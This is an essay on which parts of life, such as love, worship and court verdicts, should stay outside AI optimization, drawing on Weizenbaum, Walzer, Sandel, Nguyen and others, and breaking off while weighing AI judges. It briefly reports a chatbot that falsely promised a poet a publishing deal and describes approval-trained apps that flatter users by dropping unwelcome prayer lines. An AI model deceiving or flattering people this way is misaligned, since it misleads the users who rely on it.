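# Which parts of human life should be kept outside AI optimization

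## What keeping a part of life outside AI optimization means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions about credit, hiring, medical care and criminal sentencing. Most debate about them is over whether they do this work well and fairly. A smaller debate, which goes back to the 1970s, is over whether some parts of life should be left to people even where AI would do the work better. Those who think so disagree about which parts, and about how much AI can do in them before they are no longer left to people.

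In elections, AI can write campaign messages, talk to voters and forecast what they want. In intimate relationships, it can select a partner, coach the conversation or replace the partner. In worship, it can compose a sermon or a prayer and answer a believer's questions about doctrine. In the courts, it can draft or recommend a verdict, and could in principle deliver one. Elections, intimate relationships, worship and the courts are each a sphere, meaning a part of social life with its own goods and its own standards for distributing them.

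### Objectives and proxies

To optimize is to search a set of options for the one that scores highest on an objective, which is a rule that gives every option a number. When a delivery firm uses a program to find the shortest route, the options are the possible orders of stops, and the objective gives shorter routes higher scores. AI optimization means using an AI system to choose or steer outcomes in this way. Engineers may state the objective outright, or the system may learn it from data, as when a chatbot's training rewards answers that users rate highly.

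Suppose, using invented figures, that a dating service must choose between two policies for ranking the profiles it shows. Under policy A, the average user sends 10 messages a month, and 4% of users end up in a lasting couple. Under policy B, the average user sends 14 messages a month, and 2% end up in a lasting couple. If the service's engineers make messages the objective, the system selects B. With 100,000 users, that means 400,000 more messages a month but 2,000 fewer people in lasting couples. The system has correctly maximized the objective its engineers chose, which doesn't include couples.

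Messages serve here as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The proxy may have been a reasonable choice. People who suit each other probably do write to each other more, so in the service's old records messages and lasting couples may well have risen together. But the service can also get more messages by showing people profiles that are fun to chat with but unlikely to lead to a meeting, and by avoiding matches after which both people close their accounts. A search for the highest message count will find these methods too. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

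The obvious fix is to make lasting couples the target, in which case the system selects A. But the service must still define "lasting" (two years together, a shared address, a "yes" on a questionnaire), and any definition is another proxy, though a closer one. Public institutions also rely on proxies, with higher stakes. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes how such systems replace need with a predicted cost and merit with a score, and points out that whoever chooses these proxies makes a value judgment before the system has judged anyone.

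Goodhart's law is a reason to be careful with proxies in every part of life, but it would not apply to a measure that captured everything people care about. Someone who wants to keep love or worship out of optimization altogether therefore needs a further claim, for example that no number could capture what is good about them, or that pursuing a number damages it.

### Deciding, advising and shaping

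The dating service in the example only ranks possible partners, and people choose among them. AI can be involved in a part of life to different degrees, and much of the disagreement about what to exclude comes from people having different degrees in mind.

At one end, the AI decides, and its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. A program that set prison sentences by itself would be an example. Such delegation can be harmless. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), describes a walking robot. The person in control leaves each footstep to the machine, but chose to do so. Greene starts to worry when tasks are open-ended. An employer who sends someone to solve a problem does not tell them not to murder anyone along the way, and with a flexible machine it is hard to see how to delegate anything without delegating everything.

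An AI system may instead advise a person who decides, as when a judge reads a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The person still has the authority to decide, but may rely largely on the system's judgment. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which is called automation bias, and the temptation to do so grows as the machine gets better. John Havens, who then ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is to have people sit beside a system that works 99% of the time.

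The remaining degree, where AI shapes what people notice or want before any decision comes up, is the hardest to see. Ji explains it using a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she faces a life-changing and often irreversible choice as her own. She *converts* when something coerces her into new values, and she *drifts* when she slides into a future through inertia. Ji claims that AI can move people toward conversion or drift while they still appear to be opting, because they have options and pick one.

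Ji's most vivid case is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then offered him a publishing deal with a 100,000-yuan advance and a 30% royalty, and named a place where he should meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji acknowledges that this case is extreme, and it involves plain falsehood. A more ordinary case is a student who picks computer science because AI has made it look valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the degree used to lead to. Ji uses these cases to illustrate a concept, and they don't show how common the problem is. But if the concept is sound, requiring a human to make the final decision protects less than it seems to, because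 the person may be choosing among futures that a system has already sorted.

### Bans, reserved decisions and AI-free places

An exclusion is a rule or norm that keeps AI out of a sphere, a decision or a practice. Some exclusions ban a practice no matter who approves it. Pele reports in *Is it time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces?* that about a dozen US cities passed laws between 2019 and 2021 that restricted or prohibited police use of facial recognition, though many have backed away since 2022 because people there thought crime was rising. The European Union's AI Act also lists prohibited practices. Other exclusions require a human being to make a decision, whatever tools helped to prepare it. Others set aside a place or time without AI, such as a classroom with no screens.

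While the AI Act was still a draft, Antonio Pele, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, proposed a right to "AI-free sanctuaries". He modeled it on the old right of refuge in churches and monasteries, which the writer Shoshana Zuboff had already invoked against digital surveillance. Under Pele's provisional articles, anyone could opt out of AI support in sensitive areas for as long as they liked, without economic or social disadvantage. Everyone would also have the right to have a human make the final decision. Public authorities, together with civil society and companies, would decide which areas, such as education and health, and which groups, such as children, need protection. Pele wants stronger regulation of AI in these areas rather than a ban, and the proposal allows "moderate interference" by AI as well as none.

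An individual right to opt out works much better in some parts of life than in others. A person can pray without AI whatever other people do, but a voter who avoids chatbots will still live under a government chosen by other voters who used them.

Xie (2025), in *AI Contextual Framework*, draws the boundaries by field of activity instead. AI may operate broadly in "adaptation zones" such as supply chains and machinery maintenance. It may support but never replace human decisions in "hybrid zones" such as medical diagnosis and educational assessment. It must not replace human judgment in "non-adaptation zones" such as psychotherapy and palliative care. Xie leaves to later work the questions of who would draw these boundaries and how they would settle disputes over them. Whole fields are also rather coarse categories. A court schedules hearings, translates testimony and delivers verdicts, and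 an argument against AI verdicts has little bearing on the scheduling.

These forms of exclusion also differ in what they stop. Reserving a decision for people stops AI from making it, but AI can still give advice and influence what people see or want. Only a ban or an AI-free setting can stop that influence, and a ban covers only the practices its drafters described in advance.

### Principled and provisional exclusions

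An exclusion can be provisional, resting on present faults of AI and lapsing when someone fixes them, or principled, meant to hold even if AI performs better than people. Two people can support the same rule for these different reasons and disagree about it once the faults are fixed. Havens takes a provisional position in the interview with Conn, saying that humans need to stay in the loop "until" systems can show that leaving humans out is beneficial more often than not. Xie calls human presence in psychotherapy "ethically indispensable", which sounds principled, but part of the reason given is that AI cannot replicate emotional intelligence and moral judgment. If a future system could, that part of the case would no longer hold.

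The distinction between provisional and permanent exclusions matters more now that AI matches or beats experts at many tasks. In those tasks, lack of skill is no longer a reason to exclude it. Other provisional reasons may last longer, such as the difficulty of checking how a system reached its answer. But a permanent exclusion needs a reason that does not depend on AI doing the job badly.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023), Atay Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, proposes one way to decide which choices to keep from AI, after rejecting two popular ones. Kozlovski argues that high stakes can't be what rules AI out, since people already let it trade stocks and drive cars. A choice being personal doesn't rule AI out either, because if there were a correct answer to which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd to ignore it merely because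 the job is theirs.

On this view, the structure of the choice is what matters. Optimization presupposes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. For example, someone might have to choose between working as a musician and working as an accountant, with artistic pleasure and financial security the only values in play. Neither job seems better overall. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the accountant's salary rose by $500 a year, the musician's life still wouldn't clearly be the worse choice. So neither job is better, and they aren't equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", and a search among them has no highest-scoring option to find. A person chooses by committing to one kind of life, and so becomes someone who puts art (or security) first. An algorithm could name one of the jobs,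 but according to Kozlovski, a person who let it do so would give up the power to shape who they are.

The $500 step is the easiest to challenge. One career may be better even though we cannot tell which, and a small raise would not change that if the gap between them is larger than the raise. A better-informed machine might then be able to tell which is better. Even if the step holds, the argument protects hard choices wherever they occur, not whole spheres of life. In a criminal case, for example, there is an answer to whether the defendant fired the gun, but there may be none to how much mercy should weigh against deterrence in the sentence.

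### Weizenbaum's "Computer Power and Human Reason"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early and still influential statement of the principled view in 1976. In 1966 he had released ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and used simple rules to turn the user's words into a reply, usually a question (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Weizenbaum expected the program to amuse users, but when his secretary, who had watched him build it, tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room so that she could have privacy (*The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, The New Republic). Some psychiatrists began to suggest using such programs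 with patients.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum insisted that a computer's ability to do a task does not settle whether it should be given the task, in a passage that Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reproduces. An autopilot that keeps an aircraft on course is an appropriate use of a machine. A program that interviews psychiatric patients and writes up their profiles is also feasible, but Weizenbaum wanted no computer to take over any function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also objected to computers making court decisions. They might even reach correct ones, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

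One reason for this is that people learn some things only by having a human body, and others only because other people have treated them as human. A computer has a different history, so its intelligence will stay alien to some human affairs. Weizenbaum did not think this made computers stupid. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), a reply to a hostile review, points to a line in the book that sets no bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. Another reason is responsibility: in a 1972 article that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum feared that nobody would answer for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no basis on which to challenge it. The book also distinguishes deciding, a calculation that a programmer can automate, from choosing, which takes judgment and, according to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, makes us human.

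Weizenbaum's argument is not quite consistent about whether the exclusion is a matter of principle. He wrote that respect, understanding and love "are not technical problems", and that the limit on using computers has nothing to do with what they can do. But Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) presents him as arguing that since we "do not now" know how to make computers wise, we "ought not now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" makes that conclusion provisional, because it would no longer hold if a computer became wise.

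Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to pin the reasoning down. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduces it, with some misgivings, to roughly this:

1. It is wrong to make anyone undergo treatment as less than a whole person.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
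3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan mainly doubts the opening premise, because we sometimes want officials to treat us as anonymous units, as when we vote. Voting is a good example because it suggests that areas of life differ in how much personal understanding they call for, so an argument made for the clinic may not apply to the polling station. Buchanan also objects that the reasoning, taken to its limit, would rank the worst human decision maker above the best possible program. The review's alternative is a program that can show its reasoning to a competent person who is willing to override it. That would partly address the worry about responsibility, but not a patient's wish to be understood.

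John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. Surgeons who spend years cutting and sewing bodies may come to regard everyone, including themselves, as objects, and Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to regard themselves that way. He supported this prediction with the analogy to surgeons and no measurements. But his argument does show what a principled exclusion can look like, because the harm would come from the patient dealing with a machine at all, however skilled the machine.

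Weizenbaum's argument was weaker when he moved from tasks to whole lines of research. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, identifies the two tests Weizenbaum proposed. Weizenbaum thought scientists should reject projects whose very contemplation ought to disgust a civilized person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but noted that they might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence about which innovations are dangerous. Speech recognition is now a common feature of phones. Weizenbaum conceded that his judgments had no moral force except on himself, and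 at one point asked why the duty to protect life from being treated as an object should need explaining at all. Buchanan replied that scientists who give no reasons for stopping a line of research leave the public and its legislators with no basis for a judgment.

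## Philosophical arguments about love, worship and other goods that optimization may spoil

Weizenbaum wanted to keep some tasks from computers however capable they became, but he had no general account of why a clinic should differ from a polling station. The American political theorist Michael Walzer offered one in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that a society should not use a single rule to share out money, public office, schooling, medical care, love and divine grace. He was worried about money and political power. His theory also gives a reason to keep AI out of love or worship only if a further premise holds, which Walzer did not supply.

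### Goods, meanings and dominance

Walzer starts from the claim that people create goods together. *Abraham Kuyper and Michael Walzer* (Van Til, 2005) contrasts such goods with berries in a meadow, which any passer-by can pick. Somebody had to invent the university degree, and the members of a society share a rough idea of what it is for. Even bread can be food, the body of Christ, the symbol of the Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest. Walzer writes that if the gods demanded that people burn their bread, it would not be clear that eating was its primary use.

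Walzer also claims that what a good means determines how people should distribute it. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, reconstructs the best-known example, medical care. Modern people care a great deal about avoiding pain and living long, more than people who had little hope of old age and expected an afterlife. Since this is what we want medicine for, Walzer argues, it should go to people because they are sick, whether or not they can pay. His argument requires that Americans share this commitment to health and that the conclusion follows from it, not that most of them already favor free care, which in 1983 they plainly did not. Other goods have other standards. Affection is a good reason to marry someone, but giving that person a government job because of it is nepotism.

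Walzer accepts that some people will do better than others within each sphere, but he objects to dominance. A good is dominant when having it lets people command other goods that have no real connection with it. Monopoly is different, because it means only that a few people hold most of a single good. A family that owns most of the yachts has a monopoly of yachts. If its money also buys it a judge, a university place and a bishopric, then money is dominant. (Van Til's example is simony, the purchase of church office.) To prevent dominance, Walzer proposes that nobody should receive a good x merely because they possess some other good y, without regard to what x means. A society that follows this rule has what he calls complex equality, in which people are unequal within every sphere but success in one does not bring success in the others.

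Societies keep money in its place by not letting it buy certain things, which Walzer calls blocked exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter, lists human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, exemption from jury duty, prizes and honors, and love and friendship, among others. Walzer also includes divine grace, and cites the sale of indulgences as the abuse. He wrote that "the morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar," and did not want to abolish markets.

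The law blocks the sale of votes by punishing people who buy them. No law stops anyone from trying to buy love, which Walzer says is blocked by what people understand love to be. Someone can pay for clothes and dinners that make them better company, and can even marry for money, but nobody who understands the word "love" would say that the money had bought it.

### What a blocked use of AI would be

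Walzer does not discuss AI in the book, so a "blocked use of AI" is only an analogy with his blocked exchanges. The analogy can be narrow or broad.

On the narrow reading, AI joins money as a dominant good. Suppose a rich suitor pays for a system that studies everything a woman has posted online and tells him what to say to her, while his rivals cannot afford one. He then wins her affection partly because he owns something else. Or suppose one company runs the app where most believers ask their religious questions, and so gains influence over doctrine that no church gave it. Both cases violate Walzer's rule about x and y as it stands. But the suitor would not violate it if everybody had the same system for free.

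Someone who wants AI kept out of love would probably still object. Their complaint is that a way of deciding which suits warehouses and delivery routes has moved into a place where it doesn't belong. Van Til finds a similar worry in Abraham Kuyper, a Calvinist theologian and later Dutch prime minister, who argued in 1880 that family, church, science and business each hold their authority directly from God. Kuyper gave the state the job of guarding the boundaries between them, and on Van Til's reading this could stop cost-benefit analysis, a method from business, from becoming the norm for all human action. A method is not a good that somebody holds, though, so Walzer's rule does not reach it. His claim about meanings might, in an argument like this:

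1. What a good means to the people who share it settles the proper way to give and receive it.
2. Part of what love and worship mean is that a person does certain things in them himself or herself.
3. Therefore AI should not do those things in a person's place, even if it would do them better by some measure.

Walzer holds the first premise. The second premise excludes AI, and most of its difficulty is in deciding what "certain" covers, since nobody thinks that a lover must personally cook every dinner or that a believer must copy out the scriptures by hand. Walzer's method also doesn't explain why it should matter who does a thing. He would have us look only at what people in fact care about, so we need other philosophers for an explanation.

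### Why it might matter who does it

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a hammer, appreciate a painting, respect a stranger and love a child. A person who merely uses a hammer values it for serving their own purposes and will happily swap it for a better one. Markets suit goods that we value in this way. A gift between friends is different because much of its worth lies in who gave it and why. Anderson concludes in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990) that liberals who care about freedom and accept that there are many kinds of value should also accept tighter limits on markets than they had recognized.

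Anderson writes about markets, but the point applies fairly well to optimization too. Anyone searching for the highest score has to treat each option as replaceable by any that scores higher. A husband who would leave his wife for a woman who scored two points higher is valuing his wife in the wrong way, not loving her too little. But many people choose a dog by comparing breeds and a year later would not exchange it for any other. So Anderson's point counts more against optimizing an existing relationship than against using a ranking to find one.

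Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, separates two objections to markets that people often confuse. The first is unfairness. A poor man who sells a kidney may have had no real alternative, and making him less poor would fix that. The second is corruption, by which Sandel means that buying and selling a good can degrade it, and this may be true even when everyone is equally rich. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he also distinguishes goods that survive being sold, such as a kidney, from goods that don't, such as friendship. A wedding toast is somewhere in between. Sandel describes a website that writes toasts for a fee, and imagines a groom who weeps at his best man's speech and later learns where it came from. The speech was well written, but it worked only as long as the groom didn't know it had been bought.

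Sandel supports the claim about corruption with a field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which day-care centers in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who came late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who used to feel guilty about being late seem to have treated the fine as a price. This is good evidence that a fine can change what people think they owe one another, but whether an AI-written toast does anything similar to friendship would have to be tested separately.

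The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when a simple, usually numerical version of a person's values takes over their reasoning. The person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then enters a setting that offers the simpler version. For example, a woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and ends up pacing the kitchen at midnight, exhausted, to reach 10,000 steps. This is worse in one respect than the failures that Goodhart's law describes, because the person no longer minds that the number has diverged from what they originally valued. Nguyen thinks that people need to fit their values to their own lives, whereas a metric is the same for everyone and was chosen by an institution because it was easy to count and compare.

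Value capture could happen to a couple whose app gives their relationship a weekly score, or to a believer whose app counts consecutive days of prayer. But people also adopt a goal for the length of a board game and then drop it, as Nguyen has written, and for some users the streak may be only a reminder to pray. Value capture is therefore a risk of optimization but not inevitable, and by itself it is a stronger reason to use scores carefully than to keep optimization out of love or worship.

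### Love, from introduction to partner

Introductions are the easiest part of love to hand over to AI. People want an introduction in order to meet, and the value of meeting doesn't depend on whether a friend, a delayed train or a ranking program brought it about. A ranking can still do harm if it has the wrong objective, as with the dating service that maximized messages, and it may teach users to see one another as heights and incomes. Better objectives would help with both problems, so these objections are provisional. Walzer accepted that money could buy the clothes and dinners involved in courtship, and an introduction by AI seems similarly acceptable.

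The choice of a partner is different, because its value does depend on a person making it. Imagine that Anna marries Ben because a system rated him a 94% match. If the score is her reason, she has the same reason to leave him for someone rated 95%. Ben presumably wanted to be chosen for himself, but Anna chose him because she trusted a number. Reiner, summarizing Walzer, gives love and affection as the right reason for a romance in our society, and even an accurate score is not affection. Anna can still learn from the system that she and Ben disagree about children, think it over and decide for herself. The system replaces her choice only if she lets the score settle the matter.

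Much of what lovers tell each other is ordinary information, such as news of a late train, and it hardly matters who drafts it. But vows, apologies and declarations of love are actions as well as sentences. A program can write a wedding vow but can't make one, because the vow binds whoever says it and means it. A vow in borrowed words is therefore still a vow. A love letter loses more when AI drafts it, because part of its value is that somebody spent an evening thinking about the person who gets it. The AI draft can remove that thinking along with the labor. Raicu, in *Parenting, Politeness, Poets, and Priests* (2018), makes the same observation about lullabies, which soothe the baby but also do something "to and for the singer" and for the bond between the two. A recording would lack those effects even if it soothed babies better.

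Words, then, can depend on a person to different degrees. A man who has lost much of his speech after a stroke may put more of himself into a letter that AI helped him write than a fluent man puts into one he wrote quickly on his own. Sandel's groom suggests a practical test, which is whether the other person would still welcome the help if they knew about it. The test is imperfect because people can be wrong about what they should mind, but it catches most of the cases that seem like cheating.

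The last possibility is that AI is the partner. Being loved requires somebody who loves. If today's companion programs feel nothing, their users may get comfort, conversation and practice, which are real goods, but not love, however good the imitation. This resembles Sandel's bought friend. Nobody needs to forbid an exchange that can't take place, though users may need to be warned that they aren't being loved. This reason would no longer hold if some future system had feelings, and Raicu treats that possibility as open. Even then, a partner trained to keep the user's approval would have trouble giving love freely, because it could hardly refuse. Developers could train it to be able to refuse, but then it would no longer be optimized for the user.

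### Worship, from study to sacrament

Using AI to look things up in religious study raises few new problems. A believer who wants to know where a verse comes from, or how two schools of commentators read it, needs a correct answer, and the source of the answer matters only for its reliability. But nobody can understand a text on someone else's behalf. In traditions that treat study itself as a form of devotion, as Judaism does with the Torah, a student who reads only a summary misses the purpose of studying.

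A sermon both teaches and testifies. AI can supply the teaching, and later experiments with a robot preacher bear on whether congregations find it persuasive. Testimony needs a speaker who is himself subject to the message and can say, for example, that he too has failed to forgive his brother. So the more of a sermon a community regards as testimony, the more the sermon depends on a person. The ethicist David O'Hara, whom Raicu quotes, has two worries about machine-written poetry that also apply to sermons. He thinks poetry is a dangerous tool of persuasion because few things move people as strongly, and that a community's arts should express the heart of that community.

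Whether prayer requires a human speaker depends on the religious tradition, as Walzer's theory would lead us to expect. Most Christians, Jews and Muslims understand prayer as a person addressing God. The words can come from anywhere, but a man who sets a program to compose and recite prayers while he sleeps has not prayed in this sense. Tibetan Buddhists, however, turn wheels that contain written mantras, and streams or the wind drive some of these wheels with nobody present.

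Sacraments are the clearest case of a good that depends on a person. O'Hara wrote about a robot that recited Bible verses and gave blessings in several languages, and asked whether someone who cannot sin can hear a meaningful confession, and whether a machine can stand in for God and announce forgiveness. He also asked whether a machine could be a member of a church or would be an object used in its rites, like a chalice. Roman Catholic doctrine has long held that a sacrament works regardless of how holy the priest is, but the minister must have the right standing and intend to do what the Church does. Because neither skill nor virtue is the requirement, a machine that offered more comfort and insight than any human confessor would be no closer to being able to give absolution.

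That makes it a purer example of excluding AI on principle than anything in Weizenbaum. But it is persuasive only to people who accept the doctrine, which is reason enough for a Catholic to want a priest but gives an atheist who likes talking to the machine no reason to stop.

### Inequality and domination inside a sphere

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that complex equality is not a kind of equality at all. In *Against "Complex Equality"*, Arneson (1990) asks us to suppose that the traits that bring success at school also bring it in business, politics and love. The same people could then win in every sphere, by any margin, even if each sphere followed its own standard perfectly. Walzer expected the inequalities to be small and the winners to differ, but Arneson finds no argument for this in Walzer's book. According to Reiner, Walzer later called this expectation a "democratic wager"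 and pointed to the great range of human talents, from physical strength and memory to compassion. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related complaint in The New York Review of Books, that Walzer never gives a full picture of who would have what.

Arneson also denies that stopping dominance stops domination. On his definition, one person dominates another by exercising great control over the other's life, without being subject to similar control in return, in ways the other has good reason to find onerous or degrading. This can happen entirely within a sphere and with the support of its social meanings. Feudal custom, for example, supported lords' rule over their serfs. A preacher may have no authority outside his church and still be "a tyrant to his flock".

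This part of the critique applies to AI more than the part about equality does. Keeping AI out of marriage does nothing for a wife whose husband controls her, and may take away the one adviser he does not control. The same goes for a young member of a strict congregation with a question he dares not ask the elders. An exclusion protects whatever goes on inside the sphere, good or bad, and anyone who proposes one has to count that as a drawback.

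The rest of Arneson's attack can be answered fairly well. The case for keeping AI out of a vow or a confession needs only the claim that goods should go to people in ways that fit their meaning, so it doesn't matter whether complex equality is really a form of equality. Arneson accepts that claim, other things being equal, because he thinks institutions should suit the moral beliefs and preferences of those who live under them. He adds that both considerations are very weak when the beliefs are unreasonable or rest on ignorance. Other things are also not equal when AI does better, so a defender of exclusion has to show that AI would fail to deliver the good at all, however good its output looks. A defender can show this for absolution and for being loved by someone, to people who accept the relevant understanding of those goods, but not for introductions or Bible study.

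### Meanings that change and meanings in dispute

The Western ideal of marriage is now love, friendship or companionship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marriage and Domestic Partnership* notes that for much of history, marriage was mainly an economic and political unit that created kinship, controlled inheritance and pooled labor. A family that wanted a son-in-law with adjoining fields would have found a matching program very useful, and using one would not have conflicted with what marriage meant to them. If the meaning of marriage can change that much, an argument based on its current meaning seems to support a rule only for as long as that meaning lasts.

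People also disagree within a single society, and Dworkin thought this defeated Walzer's theory. In a 1983 exchange of letters, Walzer distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Americans who argue about affirmative action all appeal to the idea that jobs should go, at least loosely, to talent, so they share a meaning but interpret it differently. People from radically different traditions may share no such meaning, and so need a negotiated political settlement. Dworkin replied with the example of American medicine, where the state pays for some care and the rich buy better care. One can read this practice as a commitment to markets with exceptions, a commitment to need with lapses, or a principled mixture. Dworkin argued that to call one reading the best, Walzer must appeal to a standard of justice that does not come from the practices themselves, which Walzer wanted to avoid.

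Practice is similarly mixed when it comes to love. People value sincerity, but they also buy greeting cards with the feelings already printed inside. This could mean that they accept a norm of personal effort and sometimes fall short of it, or that they consider the effort optional. I doubt that data on how many people buy cards will settle which reading is right. Dworkin is right that choosing between them requires a moral judgment, so Walzer's theory can't justify keeping love outside optimization just by describing what people do and value.

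Exclusions may still be workable for worship and love because a society can get by without one answer about them, as it can't with medicine. Kuyper held that a church is sovereign within its own domain and has no power over people outside it. On that model, one congregation can refuse AI sermons while the next welcomes them. A couple can also agree to write to each other without AI. Disagreement about meaning is a strong objection to a national ban on AI love letters, but hardly any objection to a rule that a community makes for its own members.

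Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who defend markets, argue that what a payment signifies is a convention, and that we should revise the convention if it stops people from doing something useful. By the same reasoning, if an AI-written condolence note now signifies indifference, but such notes would comfort many people who otherwise get none, we should learn to read them more kindly. This seems right wherever the objection to AI is only about what its use signifies. It fails where the good is the person's own act, such as paying attention to someone. Whether a handwritten letter counts as a sign of attention depends on convention, but the attention itself is not a sign, so changing the convention wouldn't let a machine provide it for us.

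### Matchmakers and printed prayers

People relied on others in love and worship long before computers. Matchmakers and parents have arranged marriages, friends have drafted love letters for the tongue-tied, and millions of people pray in words that someone else wrote centuries ago. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of sermons for clergy to read aloud if it did not trust them to preach their own. If none of this spoiled love or worship, anyone who thinks AI would spoil them needs to explain why it is different.

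In many of these cases, AI wouldn't spoil love or worship either. The objection shows that love and worship don't have to be free of outside help, which is the reason for asking about each step separately. A program that suggests three possible partners does what a village matchmaker did. A prayer that AI drafted and a congregation then read, corrected and adopted would be hard to tell apart from any other printed prayer.

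Help that adjusts to the user, though, differs from help that stays fixed. A psalm doesn't change to suit the person saying it, so a believer who dislikes a line about forgiving enemies has to say it or knowingly leave it out. An app that generates a new prayer each morning, and learns from which ones the user finishes, will tend to drop that line, and the user ends up praying to a God who increasingly shares their opinions. Many religious traditions value fixed words partly because they include things people would rather not say, and a system trained on approval is likely to remove those things.

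The reply works less well for matchmakers, who also adapt to their clients and often earn a fee for each wedding, however the marriage turns out. A matchmaker does have to live in the same town as the couples she matched, which makes her accountable to them, but an AI service could in principle be accountable too, for instance by refunding couples who part. Nothing about the matchmaker's role shows that only a human can fill it.

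### Personal choice

An adult may know all these arguments and still want AI to choose her husband, write her letters or keep her company. It is her life, and liberals in particular are reluctant to let anyone else decide what is good for her. This objection is strongest against legal restrictions. One can think that a man who has a machine write his wedding vows is missing something without wanting the law to stop him, and Walzer himself attributed the block on buying love to people's shared understanding rather than to law.

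Love usually involves two people, and one can't consent for the other. If a program writes Ben's messages to Anna and she doesn't know, her consent to the relationship rests partly on a false belief about whom she has been talking to. Respect for choice is then a reason to tell her, and might justify a rule against passing off a system's words as one's own at length. It is no reason to stop two people who both know and don't mind.

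Consent does not always settle the matter, even when both sides give it. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) explains that, under the Stanford philosopher Debra Satz's theory, a market can be noxious even if it works efficiently, and even if both parties agree to it. In *Noxious Markets*, Satz says one reason to block a market is that people must be able to become agents who can deal with one another as rough equals. Similarly, one could argue that a person raised on AI companions that never disagree, sulk or leave might not learn how to live with someone who does. That would justify limits only if it happens, which has to be tested by experiment. Until there is evidence, it is a weak reason to override an adult's choice.

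Nguyen's argument implies that if a score has replaced what a person originally wanted, her choosing by that score is poor evidence that it serves her. Ji's student, similarly, could choose a career freely but from options that AI had already influenced. But this reasoning can be used to discredit almost any choice one dislikes, since everyone's values have outside influences. It is better used to advise the person herself, who can put the app away for a month and see whether she misses anything, than to justify others deciding for her.

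The objection is weak when applied to children, because they don't make these choices for themselves. In 2017 the toy company Mattel showed Aristotle, a device for a child's bedroom that would begin as a baby monitor, go on to play games and read stories, and eventually help with homework. Raicu reports that the pediatrician Jennifer Radesky worried that a device might become "the most responsive household member to a crying child". Her concern was that it would respond too well, so improving it would have made the problem worse. The public reaction was hostile, and Mattel canceled the product that October, before delivering any.

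## Philosophical arguments about verdicts and the right to a human decision

People can choose a church with a human priest or stay away from church altogether, but they can't opt out of a criminal court. The state enforces verdicts even on people who reject the court's idea of justice, so an argument for having humans decide verdicts must also hold for defendants who would willingly be judged by a machine. Those who make this argument usually want a right to a human decision, meaning that a human must make, or at least review, certain decisions about a person. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a version of this right.

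### What human judges could cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can send the same 100,000 cases to a human court or to an AI court. The human court would get 10,000 of them wrong, and the AI court 6,000. Insisting on human judges then means 4,000 more wrong outcomes. Some of these send an innocent person to prison, and others free a guilty one or leave an injured worker without compensation.

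The 4,000 is a net figure. If the two courts make their mistakes independently, both get the same 600 cases wrong (6% of the human court's 10,000 errors). Switching to AI would then spare the other 9,400 people whom the human court gets wrong, but it would give wrong verdicts to 5,400 people whom human judges would have judged correctly. Defendants cannot know in advance which group they will be in, only that the risk of a wrong verdict is 6% in the AI court and 10% in the human court.

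Several legal scholars would find such figures close to decisive. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas sets out their views in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* before arguing against them. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would in principle let AI replace judges once its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. For Volokh, "what matters is the result, not the process". Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, warns against assuming that a machine can do a person's work only by copying the person's methods.

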